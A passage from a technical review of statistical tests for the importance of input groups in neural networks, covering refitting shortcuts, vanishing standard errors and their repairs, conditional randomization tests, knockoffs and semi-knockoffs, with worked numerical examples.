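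In a linear model, this is the same as ordinary refitting, apart from the penalty. In the earlier example, $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$ with a correlation of 0.95, setting $x_1$ to its average of 0 leaves the prediction $x_2$ and raises the squared error by 1, about ten times the leave-out importance of 0.0975. The remaining error is $x_1 + \text{noise}$, and the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weight on $x_2$ is $x_2$. Regressing the remaining error on this gradient gives a correction of 0.95, so the new weight is 1.95, exactly as in the best reduced model. For a network, the correction is only approximate because the predictions are not linear in the weights. A penalty that is too strong makes the correction too small, so a relevant group looks more important than it is.

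In a simulation with four independent inputs and 1,000 observations, LazyVI took 0.6 seconds and retraining took 7.5, and both gave confidence intervals with about the intended coverage. With 220 sea temperatures as inputs, LazyVI took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2. LazyVI's regression involves a matrix with a row and a column for every training observation, so 10,000 observations produce 100 million entries.

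The main theoretical weakness is that Gao and colleagues prove only that the reduced model's error is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$, while confidence intervals require it to shrink *faster* than that. If the error shrinks at exactly that rate, the bias in the importance can remain as large as the standard error however much data there is. A 95% interval with a bias of one standard error contains the true value only 83% of the time. Singh and colleagues point out this problem and solve it for yes/no outcomes, under further assumptions.

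One of these assumptions is that the eigenvalues of the matrix in the regression fall off quickly. They cannot prove this for a trained network, so they check it in simulations. They also argue that it is plausible because the weights of very large networks hardly move during training. Yet their condition on the learning rate requires far fewer weights than observations, and it is hard to see how one network could meet that condition and still be large enough for this argument.

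Gao and colleagues also try a simpler shortcut. They start from the full network's weights, remove the inputs and train only briefly. For an image-recognition network, a single step gave nearly the same accuracy as full retraining and was five times faster. Starting both networks from the same weights may also make their errors more alike. But the shortcut has no theoretical guarantee, and if training stops before the network has adapted, the missing inputs will seem more important than they are.

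### Minipatches: many small models instead of two large ones

Another way to avoid refitting is to train many small models from the start, some of which happen to lack the group. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, describe an earlier method of this kind, LOCO-MP, which Zhao and Williamson call MPLOCO. The analyst draws thousands of "minipatches", each a random subset of the observations and of the inputs, and trains a model on each. The full prediction for observation $i$ averages all models trained without that observation. The reduced prediction averages only the models trained without both that observation and the input being tested. The method needs no separate test data.

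If each minipatch contains 80% of the inputs, chosen individually, the chance that it misses all ten variables of a group is about one in ten million. Zhao and Williamson therefore sample whole groups. If a minipatch contains five of 14 groups, it misses any given group 64% of the time.

They tested this on 2,000 observations and 800 inputs in 14 overlapping groups, three of which contained all the relevant inputs. With lasso models, their minipatch method and refitting both detected these three groups in all 500 datasets, with very few false positives among the other eleven. But the minipatch method gave the three relevant groups exactly the same importance. Each pair of them shares some inputs, so a minipatch without one of these groups cannot contain the others either, and the method in effect tested all three together. Refitting deletes only the group's own columns, so it avoids this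 problem.

The estimates for the irrelevant groups were slightly negative. This is probably because each minipatch holds a fixed number of groups, so leaving out an irrelevant group makes room for relevant ones. The bias makes false positives rarer, but it could hide a group with a small effect.

When only a few inputs matter, most small minipatches miss them, and models trained on those minipatches predict badly. Cheng and Zheng's new method, LOCO-AdaMP, therefore chooses minipatches over several rounds. All inputs are equally likely to be included in the first round, and those with higher estimated importance are more likely to be included in later ones. In simulations with 200 observations, its predictions were often better than those of an ordinary model trained on all the data.

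This improvement also changes what is being tested. When Cheng and Zheng leave out an input, they keep the sampling probabilities learned while it was present, so a correlated input that was rarely sampled cannot take its place, although it could after true refitting. This may partly explain why their method often detected a relevant input that had a correlation of 0.9 with an irrelevant one, while LOCO-MP and ordinary LOCO did not.

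The theory covers numerical outcomes, squared error and single inputs. It also requires a sample size much larger than $m^{8(T-1)}$, where $m$ is the average number of inputs per minipatch and $T$ is the number of rounds. Cheng and Zheng used five rounds and, with 50 inputs in total, an $m$ of 15, which gives $15^{32}$, or about $10^{37}$. This is a worst-case condition, and in their simulations the 90% intervals mostly had about the right coverage. The evidence for the method at realistic sample sizes therefore comes from those simulations, which used ridge regression, decision trees and kernel ridge regression as the small models, not neural networks.

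The results of both minipatch methods apply to the ensemble of small models, so an analyst who wants to test an existing network would have to replace it with the ensemble. The saving in computation is also doubtful for networks, because LOCO-AdaMP trained 18,000 small models in these simulations, whereas refitting with five folds needs 255 networks for 50 groups. Minipatches are attractive when the small models train in a fraction of a second or when there are thousands of groups to test.

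## Why the standard error vanishes for an irrelevant group, and the repairs

A p-value describes what would happen if the group were irrelevant, but with refitting, the usual standard error breaks down in that case. If the liver markers add nothing to the other inputs, the best function of all the inputs is also the best function without the markers. Every patient's loss difference is then zero, and so is the standard deviation of these differences. Trained networks only approximate this function, but the better the approximation, the smaller the differences and their standard error become.

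### A ratio of two vanishing numbers

A shrinking standard error would do no harm if the average difference shrank faster. For squared error, let $\varepsilon$ be the noise in the outcome, $a$ the full network's error (its prediction minus the best prediction) and $b$ the reduced network's error. For an irrelevant group, the reduced model's loss minus the full model's loss is

$$d = (\varepsilon - b)^2 - (\varepsilon - a)^2 = 2\varepsilon(a - b) + b^2 - a^2.$$

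The term $2\varepsilon(a-b)$ averages to zero and accounts for nearly all of the spread in $d$. The average of $d$ comes from $b^2 - a^2$ and equals the difference between the two networks' excess errors. If both networks are typically wrong by $\delta$, the standard deviation of $d$ is proportional to $\delta$ and its average to $\delta^2$. With $m$ test observations, the average divided by its standard error is then proportional to $\sqrt{m}\,\delta$. The normal test is valid only if this ratio tends to zero, so $\delta$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$. Even in a correctly specified linear regression, $\delta$ shrinks only as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training observations. The rate $n^{-1/4}$, roughly what the theory requires for a relevant group, is far too slow here.

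The following example uses training and test sets of equal size $n$, a noise variance of 1, and networks whose errors are unrelated and shrink like $n^{-1/4}$. One network's average squared error $\delta^2$ is always 20% larger than the other's. The test is one-sided at the 5% level:

| $n$ | Standard deviation of $d$ | Type-I error rate if the reduced network is worse | If the full network is worse |
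|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 10% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 17% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 69% | under 0.01% |

More data makes the test worse in both cases. Williamson and colleagues describe the same two outcomes in general terms. Depending on how the analyst fits the models, the type-I error rate either is uncontrolled or tends to zero. Dai and colleagues observed an uncontrolled error rate in a simulation with neural networks. Their uncorrected test declared an irrelevant group relevant in 8.3% of datasets with 2,000 observations, 10.9% with 6,000 and 19.3% with 10,000.

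The standard error vanishes for an irrelevant group because leave-out importance is a square. As Verdinelli and Wasserman note, under squared error it equals the average squared difference between the best predictions with and without the group. Estimating the square of a mean has the same problem. If the observations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, the usual standard error of $\bar x^2$ as an estimate of $\mu^2$ is $2|\mu|/\sqrt{n}$, which is zero when $\mu = 0$. Dividing $\bar x^2$ by this standard error, with $\bar x$ in place of $\mu$, gives the test statistic $\sqrt{n}\,|\bar x|/2$. When $\mu = 0$, this is half the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and it exceeds 1.645 only 0.1% of the time.

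In a linear model, what remains after the leading term vanishes still has a known distribution on the scale of $1/n$, and the F-test uses it as its numerator. Williamson and colleagues do not expect anything similar for flexible learners, because the remaining errors from estimating the two best functions usually shrink more slowly than $1/n$ and follow no known distribution.

### The dispute over conditional shuffling

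Papers disagree about whether the standard error also vanishes in conditional shuffling, which uses a single network. Chamma and colleagues state that the test statistic becomes standard normal for an irrelevant input, and that their variance estimate, unlike that of Williamson and colleagues, does not vanish. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that it does. They use the influence function, which describes how much each observation moves an estimate in large samples. The best prediction function ignores an irrelevant input, so redrawing that input changes no prediction and no loss. The influence function is therefore zero for every observation, just as in refitting.

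They are right about the variance. It stays above zero for a fixed network that responds to the input, but it tends to zero as the network learns to ignore the input, which the proof by Chamma and colleagues requires. Their printed algorithm doesn't prevent this, because the standard deviation it divides by also tends to zero.

The printed formula also lacks the factor $\sqrt{n}$ mentioned earlier for the group version. Suppose the average difference for a relevant input is 0.3 standard deviations. The formula then gives $z = 0.3$ and a p-value of 0.38 whatever the sample size, whereas the correct $z$ with 1,000 observations is 9.5. For an irrelevant input, the printed formula would almost never give a p-value below 5%. Chamma and colleagues report rejection rates close to 5%, so their software probably includes the factor.

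However, the statistic can still be normal when the variance vanishes, because multiplying all the differences by the same small number leaves the ratio unchanged. The test fails under refitting because the average of $b^2 - a^2$ is nonzero. Under conditional shuffling with an accurate sampler, the expected average difference for an irrelevant group is exactly zero. For any fixed network that responds to the group, the statistic then becomes standard normal as the test set grows. In the linear case with an estimated sampler, the bias shrinks faster than the standard error. The conclusion of Chamma and colleagues can therefore hold even though their claim about the variance is wrong.

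This defence depends on the sampler, and simulations give conflicting results on how well the uncorrected test works in practice. If the network has learned to ignore the group completely, every difference is zero and the statistic is $0/0$, which software should treat as non-significant.

### Separate observations for the two models

Williamson and colleagues repair refitting by evaluating the two models on different patients. With ten folds, the procedure is:

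1. For each odd-numbered fold, train the full model on the other nine folds and compute its performance on the fold left out.
2. For each even-numbered fold, do the same with the reduced model.
3. Average the five performances of each model to get $V_{full}$ and $V_{red}$.
4. Compute

$$t = \frac{V_{full} - V_{red}}{\sqrt{\hat\eta^2_{full}/n_1 + \hat\eta^2_{red}/n_2}}$$

and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if $t$ exceeds 1.645. Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observations in the odd and even folds, and each $\hat\eta^2$ estimates how much one observation's contribution to that model's performance varies.

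The split into odd and even folds is done in addition to cross-fitting, so that the two networks are tested on different patients. These patients have different noise, so the standard error no longer vanishes even if the two networks are identical. It still vanishes if none of the inputs can predict the outcome, because the best prediction is then the same for everyone and the variance of the estimated R-squared vanishes for each model separately.

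The networks still need to learn quickly, but a rate faster than $n^{-1/4}$ is again enough. In the table's example, where the rate is exactly $n^{-1/4}$, using separate halves would give a type-I error rate of about 6% at every sample size when the reduced network is worse.

The price is a large loss of precision. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and both networks classify about 85% of them correctly. With 500 patients for each network, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

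$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500}} = 0.0226.$$

For a significant result, the full model's accuracy must therefore be higher by at least $1.645 \times 0.0226 = 0.037$, or 3.7 percentage points. If the hospital instead evaluates both networks on all 1,000 patients, the comparison depends only on patients whom exactly one network classifies correctly. If these are 2% of patients, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.02/1000} = 0.0045$, and a gain of 0.7 percentage points is enough. The hospital would need about 25,000 patients to reach the same precision with separate halves.

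The paired standard error is small, but it vanishes when the group is irrelevant. If the two networks disagree about only three patients and the full network is right about all three, the paired statistic is 1.73 and the normal p-value is 0.04, although this happens one time in eight when each network is equally likely to be right.

Williamson and colleagues also give a two-sided confidence interval for the importance. They warn against using it as a test, because importance cannot be negative and the interval assigns half of its error probability to the negative side. Using it as a test in this example would raise the required gain from 3.7 to 4.4 points.

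### Added noise

Dai and colleagues keep the paired comparison and add artificial noise to it. They replace the group's values with a constant, train the second network on these altered data, and compute for each test observation

$$d_i = \text{loss of the reduced model} - \text{loss of the full model} + \rho\, e_i,$$

where the $e_i$ are independent standard normal numbers from a random number generator. The standard deviation of the $d_i$ can then no longer fall towards zero, because the noise alone contributes $\rho$.

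The noise increases the standard error but does not remove the bias, which must still be small relative to the standard error. If the difference in the two networks' excess errors shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$, the size $m$ of the test set must grow more slowly than $n^{2\gamma}$. For networks whose typical error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, $\gamma$ is 1/2, so $m$ must grow more slowly than $n$. Without noise, the squared-error calculation above would require $m$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$.

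Since $\gamma$ is unknown, Dai and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies the condition for any positive $\gamma$. It assigns 1,000 of 2,000 observations to the test set, but only 1,664 of 100,000. The rule uses most of the extra data to improve the networks, so if the differences keep the same standard deviation, fifty times as much data reduces the standard error by only 22%.

Their less wasteful alternative chooses the split and the noise level from the data. The analyst shuffles the group to make it irrelevant, trains both networks on the shuffled data, and then reshuffles the test data many times to count false positives. The analyst then picks the smallest noise level on a list from 0.01 to 1 that keeps the estimated type-I error rate at or below 5%. But shuffling also breaks the group's correlation with the other inputs, so noise that is enough for an uncorrelated group may be too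 little for a correlated one.

Another disadvantage is that two analysts with the same data and networks can get different p-values. Dai and colleagues reduce the role of chance by repeating the analysis, usually on three to ten random splits, and combining the p-values. In one version, the analyst sorts $U$ p-values, multiplies the $q$-th smallest by $U/q$, takes the smallest result and multiplies it by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/U$. For p-values of 0.004, 0.010, 0.015, 0.08 and 0.30, the combined p-value is $0.02 \times 2.28 = 0.046$.

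They also describe a test without noise that splits the test set in half, one half for each network, much like the method of Williamson and colleagues. They conclude from their large-sample formulas that adding noise gives a more powerful test than this second split, but that depends on the noise level.

### An enlarged standard error

Verdinelli and Wasserman instead add a term to the threshold. In the version that Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the estimated importance exceeds

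$$1.645 \times \text{standard error} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $c$ can be any positive constant. Verdinelli and Wasserman base it on the variability of the outcome. For an irrelevant group, the estimate varies by much less than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the extra term eventually exceeds any chance fluctuation. The type-I error rate therefore tends to zero instead of 5%, which makes the test valid but costs power.

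The following comparison shows the gain in accuracy each method requires in the hospital example, with all 1,000 patients as test data for the paired methods. The enlarged standard error uses $c = 0.5$, the standard deviation of a yes/no outcome when half the patients have the disease.

| Method | Gain needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Paired comparison without repair | 0.7 points |
| Added noise, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.9 points |
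| Enlarged standard error | 2.3 points |
| Added noise, $\rho = 0.5$ | 2.7 points |
| Separate halves | 3.7 points |
| Added noise, $\rho = 1$ | 5.3 points |

Adding noise at a level of 1 therefore weakens the test more than using separate halves does here, because differences in accuracy are small. Squared errors vary much more in a problem with a noise variance of 1, so the same added noise would weaken the test far less than splitting would.

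For conditional shuffling, Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose replacing $c/\sqrt{n}$ with a smaller term, $c/n^\gamma$ with $\gamma$ below 2, because the average bias in the linear case shrinks like $1/n^2$. They justify this with Markov's inequality, by which the chance that a quantity exceeds a threshold is at most the quantity's average divided by the threshold. But the inequality applies only to quantities that are never negative, and an estimated importance can be negative. In the linear case with refitting, the average for an irrelevant input is below zero, so the formula would bound a probability by a negative number.

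The proposal also accounts only for the average bias, not random variation. In the linear case, the standard error shrinks like $1/n$, so a term of order $1/n$ raises the threshold noticeably, but a term of order $1/n^2$ soon becomes negligible. This fits the simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, in which the quadratic term did not control the type-I error rate.

### Sign and Wilcoxon tests

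For conditional shuffling, Reyero Lobo and colleagues also propose the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which need no standard error. The analyst rebuilds the group once for each test observation, then applies either test to the differences in the network's loss between the real and rebuilt data.

If the sampler draws from the correct distribution and the group is irrelevant, swapping the group's real and rebuilt values does not change the joint distribution of the data. Each loss difference is then as likely to be $+0.01$ as $-0.01$, which is the symmetry that the Wilcoxon test requires. This symmetry holds for any network and any group size. Refitting does not produce it, because the full and reduced models are different functions with different errors. Averaging the losses over many redraws would also break the symmetry, so the analyst should use a single redraw per observation.

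In practice the sampler is an estimate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the type-I error rate exceeds the chosen level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and the correct conditional distribution. This distance is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The proof uses the distance for the whole test set at once, so small errors add up. Suppose the chosen level is 5%, the group is a single variable that is normally distributed given the other inputs, and the sampler's mean is off by 2% of a standard deviation. With 1,000 test observations the distance is about 0.25, so the upper bound on the type-I error rate is about 30%. With 10,000 observations, the bound rises to 73%. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error rate may be much closer to 5%.

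### A covariance instead of a difference in losses

The projected covariance measure, a test by Lundborg and colleagues, avoids comparing losses. It extends the generalised covariance measure by replacing the single input with a function of the inputs learned from the data:

1. On one half of the data, train a network on all the inputs and use it to construct a function $h(X)$ that captures what the group seems to add to the prediction.
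2. On the other half, predict both $Y$ and $h(X)$ from the inputs outside the group.
3. Multiply the two prediction errors for each observation, and divide the average product by its standard error.

For an irrelevant group, $h$ may be very small, but this does not affect the test, because dividing $h$ by 1,000 divides both the average product and its standard error by 1,000. The products average to zero if the regressions in step 2 are accurate, since the noise in $Y$ is unrelated to anything the group could contribute. Compared with the earlier formula for $d$, the test keeps a product like $2\varepsilon(a-b)$ and drops the troublesome $b^2 - a^2$.

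Learning $h$ also gives the test power in the two-coin example, where the older measure has none. If the group is the first coin and the network learns the rule, $h$ is $+1/2$ when the coins differ and $-1/2$ when they match. The two prediction errors then have the same sign, and their product is always $+1/4$.

The drawbacks are that the test uses only half of the data for the final comparison and needs extra regressions for every group. Those regressions must be accurate relative to the size of $h$, which is hard when $h$ is little more than fitted noise. Like leave-out importance under squared error, the measure cannot detect a group that affects only the spread of the outcome.

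### Testing against a minimum importance

With enough data, even a group of negligible importance becomes statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a threshold $\beta$ in advance and testing the $\beta$-null, the null hypothesis that the leave-out importance lies between 0 and $\beta$. The analyst subtracts $\beta$ from the numerator of $t$ and proceeds as before. If the hospital considers gains of up to one percentage point irrelevant, the test on separate halves requires an observed gain of 4.7 points instead of 3.7.

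Williamson and colleagues keep the separate halves in this test because the null hypothesis still includes an importance of exactly zero. This precaution seems unnecessary for a fixed positive $\beta$ and a large sample. If the importance is zero, the estimate tends to zero and the numerator tends to $-\beta$. As the standard error vanishes, the statistic becomes strongly negative, which makes a false positive less likely.

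A paired comparison might therefore be enough. In the hospital example, it would require a gain of about 1.7 points, less than half the gain that separate halves require to test for any importance. The comparison works only if $\beta$ is clearly larger than the difference between the two networks' excess errors, which the hospital could estimate by training the same model several times. The hospital must also accept that the test will treat a group as irrelevant even if it truly improves accuracy by half a point.

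## Exact tests for when the distribution of the inputs is known

The sign test for conditional shuffling would be exact if the analyst could draw the group from its true distribution given the other inputs. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) build a general approach on this idea in *Panning for Gold*. They assume that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the inputs but nothing about how the outcome depends on them, whereas classical regression assumes a simple formula for the outcome and very little about the inputs. Researchers know the joint distribution exactly if they choose the inputs themselves, for example by varying the settings of a climate model at random.

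### The conditional randomization test

The test works as follows for a group:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that tends to be large when the outcome depends on the group, such as minus the test error of a network trained on all the inputs. Compute it on the real data.
2. For every observation, draw new values of the whole group from their distribution given that observation's other inputs, ignoring the outcome.
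3. Recompute $T$ on the altered data, repeating any training it involves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get $K$ values $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(K)}$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T^{(k)} \ge T\}}{K+1}.$$

If the liver markers are irrelevant once the other inputs are known, then among patients with the same other inputs, the disease carries no information about the markers. The real markers are therefore one more draw from the distribution used in step 2, so the real $T$ is equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ values computed from the real and altered datasets.

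With 99 redraws, there are 100 values of $T$, including the real one. If three of the redrawn values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+3)/100 = 0.04$. The 1 counts the real dataset itself, and without it the p-value could be zero. The p-value is at most 0.05 only if the real value ranks among the top five of 100, which has a probability of 5% for an irrelevant group. Ties can only make false positives rarer.

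This argument holds for any learner. A badly trained network reduces the test's power but doesn't make it invalid, because the statistic is equally poor on the real and the redrawn data. Training noise doesn't make the test invalid either, because each value of $T$ comes from its own training run. Candès and colleagues describe the test for single inputs, but their proof also covers groups because it doesn't require the tested variable to be single.

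Shah and Peters's impossibility theorem does not apply to this test, because knowing the distribution of the inputs rules out most of the distributions in $\mathcal{P}_0$. In their construction, another input encodes the group's value in its far decimal places. An analyst who knew this would redraw almost the same value for the group every time, so the redrawn data would hardly differ from the real data and there would be no grounds for rejecting the null hypothesis.

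Because the test is of the conditional null hypothesis, it can also detect a group that affects only the spread of the outcome, as long as the statistic uses the predicted probability distribution.

### The cost of refitting

Testing 50 groups with 99 redraws each requires training 4,951 networks, compared with 255 for leave-group-out refitting with five folds. Correcting for multiple tests requires even more networks. If the analyst divides the 5% level by 50, a group is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.001, which requires at least 999 redraws per group and about 50,000 networks in total.

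The test can be too slow even with linear models. Candès and colleagues applied it to simulated datasets with 400 observations and 600 inputs, using lasso-penalized logistic regression. This took about three years of total computing time, despite several shortcuts.

A later variant, the distilled test by Liu and colleagues, needs only one computationally demanding regression per input. As Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe it, the analyst predicts the outcome from the other inputs and then tests whether the input being tested explains the remainder. This can miss interactions. In the two-coin example, the second coin doesn't help predict the outcome, so the remainder is the outcome minus its average, which is unrelated to the first coin alone.

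### One trained network and held-out data

Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, avoid refitting by choosing a statistic that involves no training. The analyst trains one network on part of the data and uses its average loss on the rest as the statistic. For each redraw, the analyst replaces the group in the test data and runs the same network again. The p-value is

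$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \text{loss on redraw } k \le \text{loss on the real data}\}}{K+1}.$$

Testing 50 groups with 999 redraws each takes one trained network and about 50,000 rounds of prediction. The test is exact even if an adversary chooses the network, as long as the network is fixed before anyone looks at the test data.

The test ranks losses and never divides by a standard error, so the vanishing standard error is not a problem. If the network ignores the group completely, all the losses are equal and the p-value is 1.

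The main drawback is lower power, since only the test data contribute to the comparison. Tansey and colleagues therefore propose a version with cross-fitting, but they have not proved that it is valid. Each observation helps evaluate one network and train the others, so the folds' losses are not independent. In their simulations, the cross-fitted version's p-values were valid or too large.

Because the average loss is a sum over observations, the analyst can speed up the predictions by computing each observation's loss once at a grid of possible input values and then looking up the losses for each redraw. This works well for a single input but not for a large group. With 20 grid values per variable, a group of ten variables would need $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, combinations for each observation.

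### False discoveries and knockoffs

An analyst who tests many groups may care less about the type-I error rate than about the share of reported groups that are irrelevant. Suppose 40 of 50 groups are irrelevant. Testing each group at the 5% level gives about two false positives. If six of the ten relevant groups are also detected, about a quarter of the reported groups are irrelevant. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this share, which is counted as zero if no groups are reported.

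The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is one way to control the false discovery rate. For a target rate $q$ and $m$ groups, the analyst sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and reports the $k$ groups with the smallest p-values. The procedure requires a p-value for every group, and it is not guaranteed to keep the rate at or below $q$ when the p-values depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

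Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without p-values. The analyst creates an artificial copy of every input, called a knockoff, without using the outcome. The joint distribution of all inputs and copies must stay the same when any set of inputs trades places with its copies. This is stricter than the requirement for the conditional randomization test, where the analyst redraws one group at a time. The analyst then trains one model on the inputs and copies together and computes

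$$W_j = \text{importance of input } j - \text{importance of its copy}.$$

Swapping an input with its copy must reverse the sign of its own $W_j$ and leave all the others unchanged. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs for irrelevant inputs are then independent fair coin flips. The number of inputs with $W_j \le -t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant inputs have $W_j \ge t$. The analyst picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

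$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects every input with $W_j \ge t$. If twelve inputs have $W_j \ge 0.5$ and one has $W_j \le -0.5$, the estimated false discovery rate at that threshold is $2/12$, or 17%, which is low enough for a target of 20%.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, this rule selects either no inputs or at least $1/q$ inputs, which is ten at a target of 10%. This matters more for groups than for single inputs, because there are fewer groups. A doctor with 50 groups of markers, only three of which are relevant, will probably find nothing.

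Knockoffs for single variables also work poorly when inputs are strongly correlated, because the copies must resemble the originals. Zhu and Zhao (2019), in *Deep-gKnock*, use group knockoffs, which Dai and Barber had introduced for linear regression in 2016. Only whole groups have to be exchangeable with their copies. For jointly normal inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the originals and copies together have the covariance matrix

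$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - S \\ \Sigma - S & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}.$$

$S$ must be diagonal for single inputs, but for groups it may have a block of nonzero entries for each group. For example, two inputs may have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. If both single-variable knockoffs must have the same correlation with their originals, that correlation is at least 0.9, so a model can barely distinguish the copies from the originals. If the pair forms one group and is independent of all other inputs, the copies can be independent of the originals. But strong correlation with inputs outside the group again makes the copies hard to distinguish from the originals.

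The first layer of Zhu and Zhao's network combines each group and its copy into one weighted sum. The remaining layers receive only this sum, so the relative influence of the group and its copy depends on their weights, which are used to compute the network's $W_j$. A single weighted sum may capture only part of a group's effect, for example when the outcome depends on the product of two of its variables. This reduces power but affects the originals and copies equally.

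### Why a loss difference breaks the symmetry

An analyst who already has a trained network can't avoid training another on twice as many inputs by setting $W_j$ to the rise in the existing network's loss when a copy replaces group $j$. Swapping a different group with its copy changes the network's predictions and therefore $W_j$, which violates the condition that the other groups' statistics stay the same.

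Tansey and colleagues tried the shortcut of redrawing each input separately and found that it failed to control the false discovery rate for some models. With this shortcut, the signs of the loss differences can be dependent. Suppose two irrelevant inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and a fitted linear model gives them small weights with opposite signs. Their loss differences then have the same sign about 65% of the time in large samples, instead of 50%. As a result, the two inputs tend to be false positives together, and the count of negative values is a less reliable guide to the number of false positives. Properly built knockoffs weaken this dependence but do not restore the exact symmetry.

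### When the analyst has to estimate the distribution

Outside designed experiments, the analyst usually has to estimate the distribution of the group given the other inputs. The type-I error rate can then exceed its level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove this bound for the sign and Wilcoxon tests, and it also holds for the conditional and holdout randomization tests if the analyst fits the sampler on separate data. The p-value would be exact if an irrelevant group's real values also came from the estimated distribution. They come from the true distribution instead, which changes the probability of any event, including a rejection, by at most the total variation distance.

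Keeping the bound low takes a lot of data. Suppose there are 1,000 test observations, the tested variable is normal given 20 other inputs, and the analyst estimates its mean by linear regression, with the variance known. For a test at the 5% level, the regression needs about 1.3 million observations to keep the bound on the type-I error rate at 10%. For a group of ten variables, it needs about 13 million. These observations don't need outcomes, so having plenty of data without outcomes helps a lot.

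Actual error rates may be much lower than the bound, because the bound must hold even for a statistic that reacts to exactly the errors the sampler makes. In one simulation of knockoffs by Candès and colleagues, the estimated covariance matrix was off by nearly 50%, yet power and the false discovery rate hardly changed. When the estimate followed the observed data too closely, the knockoffs became too similar to the original variables, which reduced power but did not add false discoveries.

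Tansey and colleagues try to make the p-value itself cautious. They fit 100 density models to resampled data to get lower and upper estimates of how probable each redraw is. Redraws that count against the group's relevance get a high weight, and the others get a low one. In the example with 99 redraws, suppose the three with a loss no higher than the real one each get a weight of 1.5, and the other 96 a weight of 0.7. The p-value rises from 0.04 to

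$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 1.5}{1 + 3 \times 1.5 + 96 \times 0.7} = 0.076.$$

They prove that this correction is conservative in the limit of many redraws if the weights are large and small enough on average. In practice, they use the geometric mean of the probability ratios over the observations, whereas the exact weight for a redrawn dataset is the product of these ratios. With 100 observations and a ratio of 1.05 for each, the product is about 130 but the geometric mean is only 1.05, and weights this mild are not guaranteed to be enough.

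### A pretrained network for tables

*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) uses TabPFN for both the prediction and the redraws. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its developers trained it on a large collection of artificial tables. It takes a table of observations and new rows with one column missing, and returns a probability distribution for each missing value without any change to its weights.

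Salem gives TabPFN 80% of the data and uses the rest for testing. The statistic is the average log probability density that TabPFN assigns to the real outcomes. To redraw an input, Salem has TabPFN predict 200 quantiles of that input's distribution given the other inputs, then picks one at random for each observation. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the p-value. The procedure is a holdout randomization test in which a single pretrained network serves as both the predictor and the sampler. Its statistic can also detect effects on the spread of the outcome.

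Salem describes the p-values as valid in finite samples, but this holds only if TabPFN's distribution for the input is correct. In a simulation with two strongly correlated inputs, the type-I error rate was 10%. Salem attributes this to errors in that distribution, but the rate was estimated from only 20 tests, so chance could also explain it.

### Methods that do not require the full distribution

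Semi-knockoffs, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, need only two averages instead of a whole distribution. They also let the analyst use the same data for training and testing. For a single continuous input $X_j$, the method works as follows:

1. Predict $X_j$ from the other inputs. Add shuffled residuals to the predictions, as in conditional shuffling, to get a first imputation.
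2. Predict $X_j$ from the other inputs *and the outcome*. Add shuffled residuals again to get a second imputation.
3. Compute the trained network's loss for each observation with each imputation.
4. Compare the two sets of losses with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test.

If $X_j$ is irrelevant, the outcome does not help to predict it, so the two exact predictions are the same and neither imputation has an advantage. The comparison does not use the real values of $X_j$, so it does no harm that the network was trained on them. Unrealistic imputed values do no harm either, because both imputations are unrealistic in the same way, so the method does not need the additive innovation assumption of conditional shuffling.

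If $X_j$ is relevant, the second imputation usually fits the outcome better. For example, suppose $X_j$ is standard normal and independent of the other inputs, and $y = X_j + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. If the network uses $X_j$ as its prediction of $y$, its expected squared error is 3 with the first imputation and 1 with the second.

But if $y = X_j^2 + \text{noise}$, positive and negative values of $X_j$ are equally likely for any outcome. The average of $X_j$ is then the same for every outcome, so the two imputations have the same distribution and the test has no power, even though $X_j$ may be the only input that matters. Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model for the second imputation can miss complex relationships, but in this example even a perfect model misses the relationship between $X_j$ and $y$.

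Semi-knockoffs can also control the false discovery rate. Both sides of each comparison are artificial, and the analyst shuffles the residuals separately for each input, so the signs for irrelevant inputs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Ordinary loss differences lack this symmetry.

The guarantees for the type-I error rate and the false discovery rate both assume that the analyst knows the two conditional averages exactly. When the averages are estimated, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the distributions of the two losses approach each other at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the imputations use penalized linear regression and the network and loss are smooth enough. They only conjecture that the error rates remain controlled. This convergence rate is not enough by itself to guarantee control, because a test with $n$ observations can detect a difference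 of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

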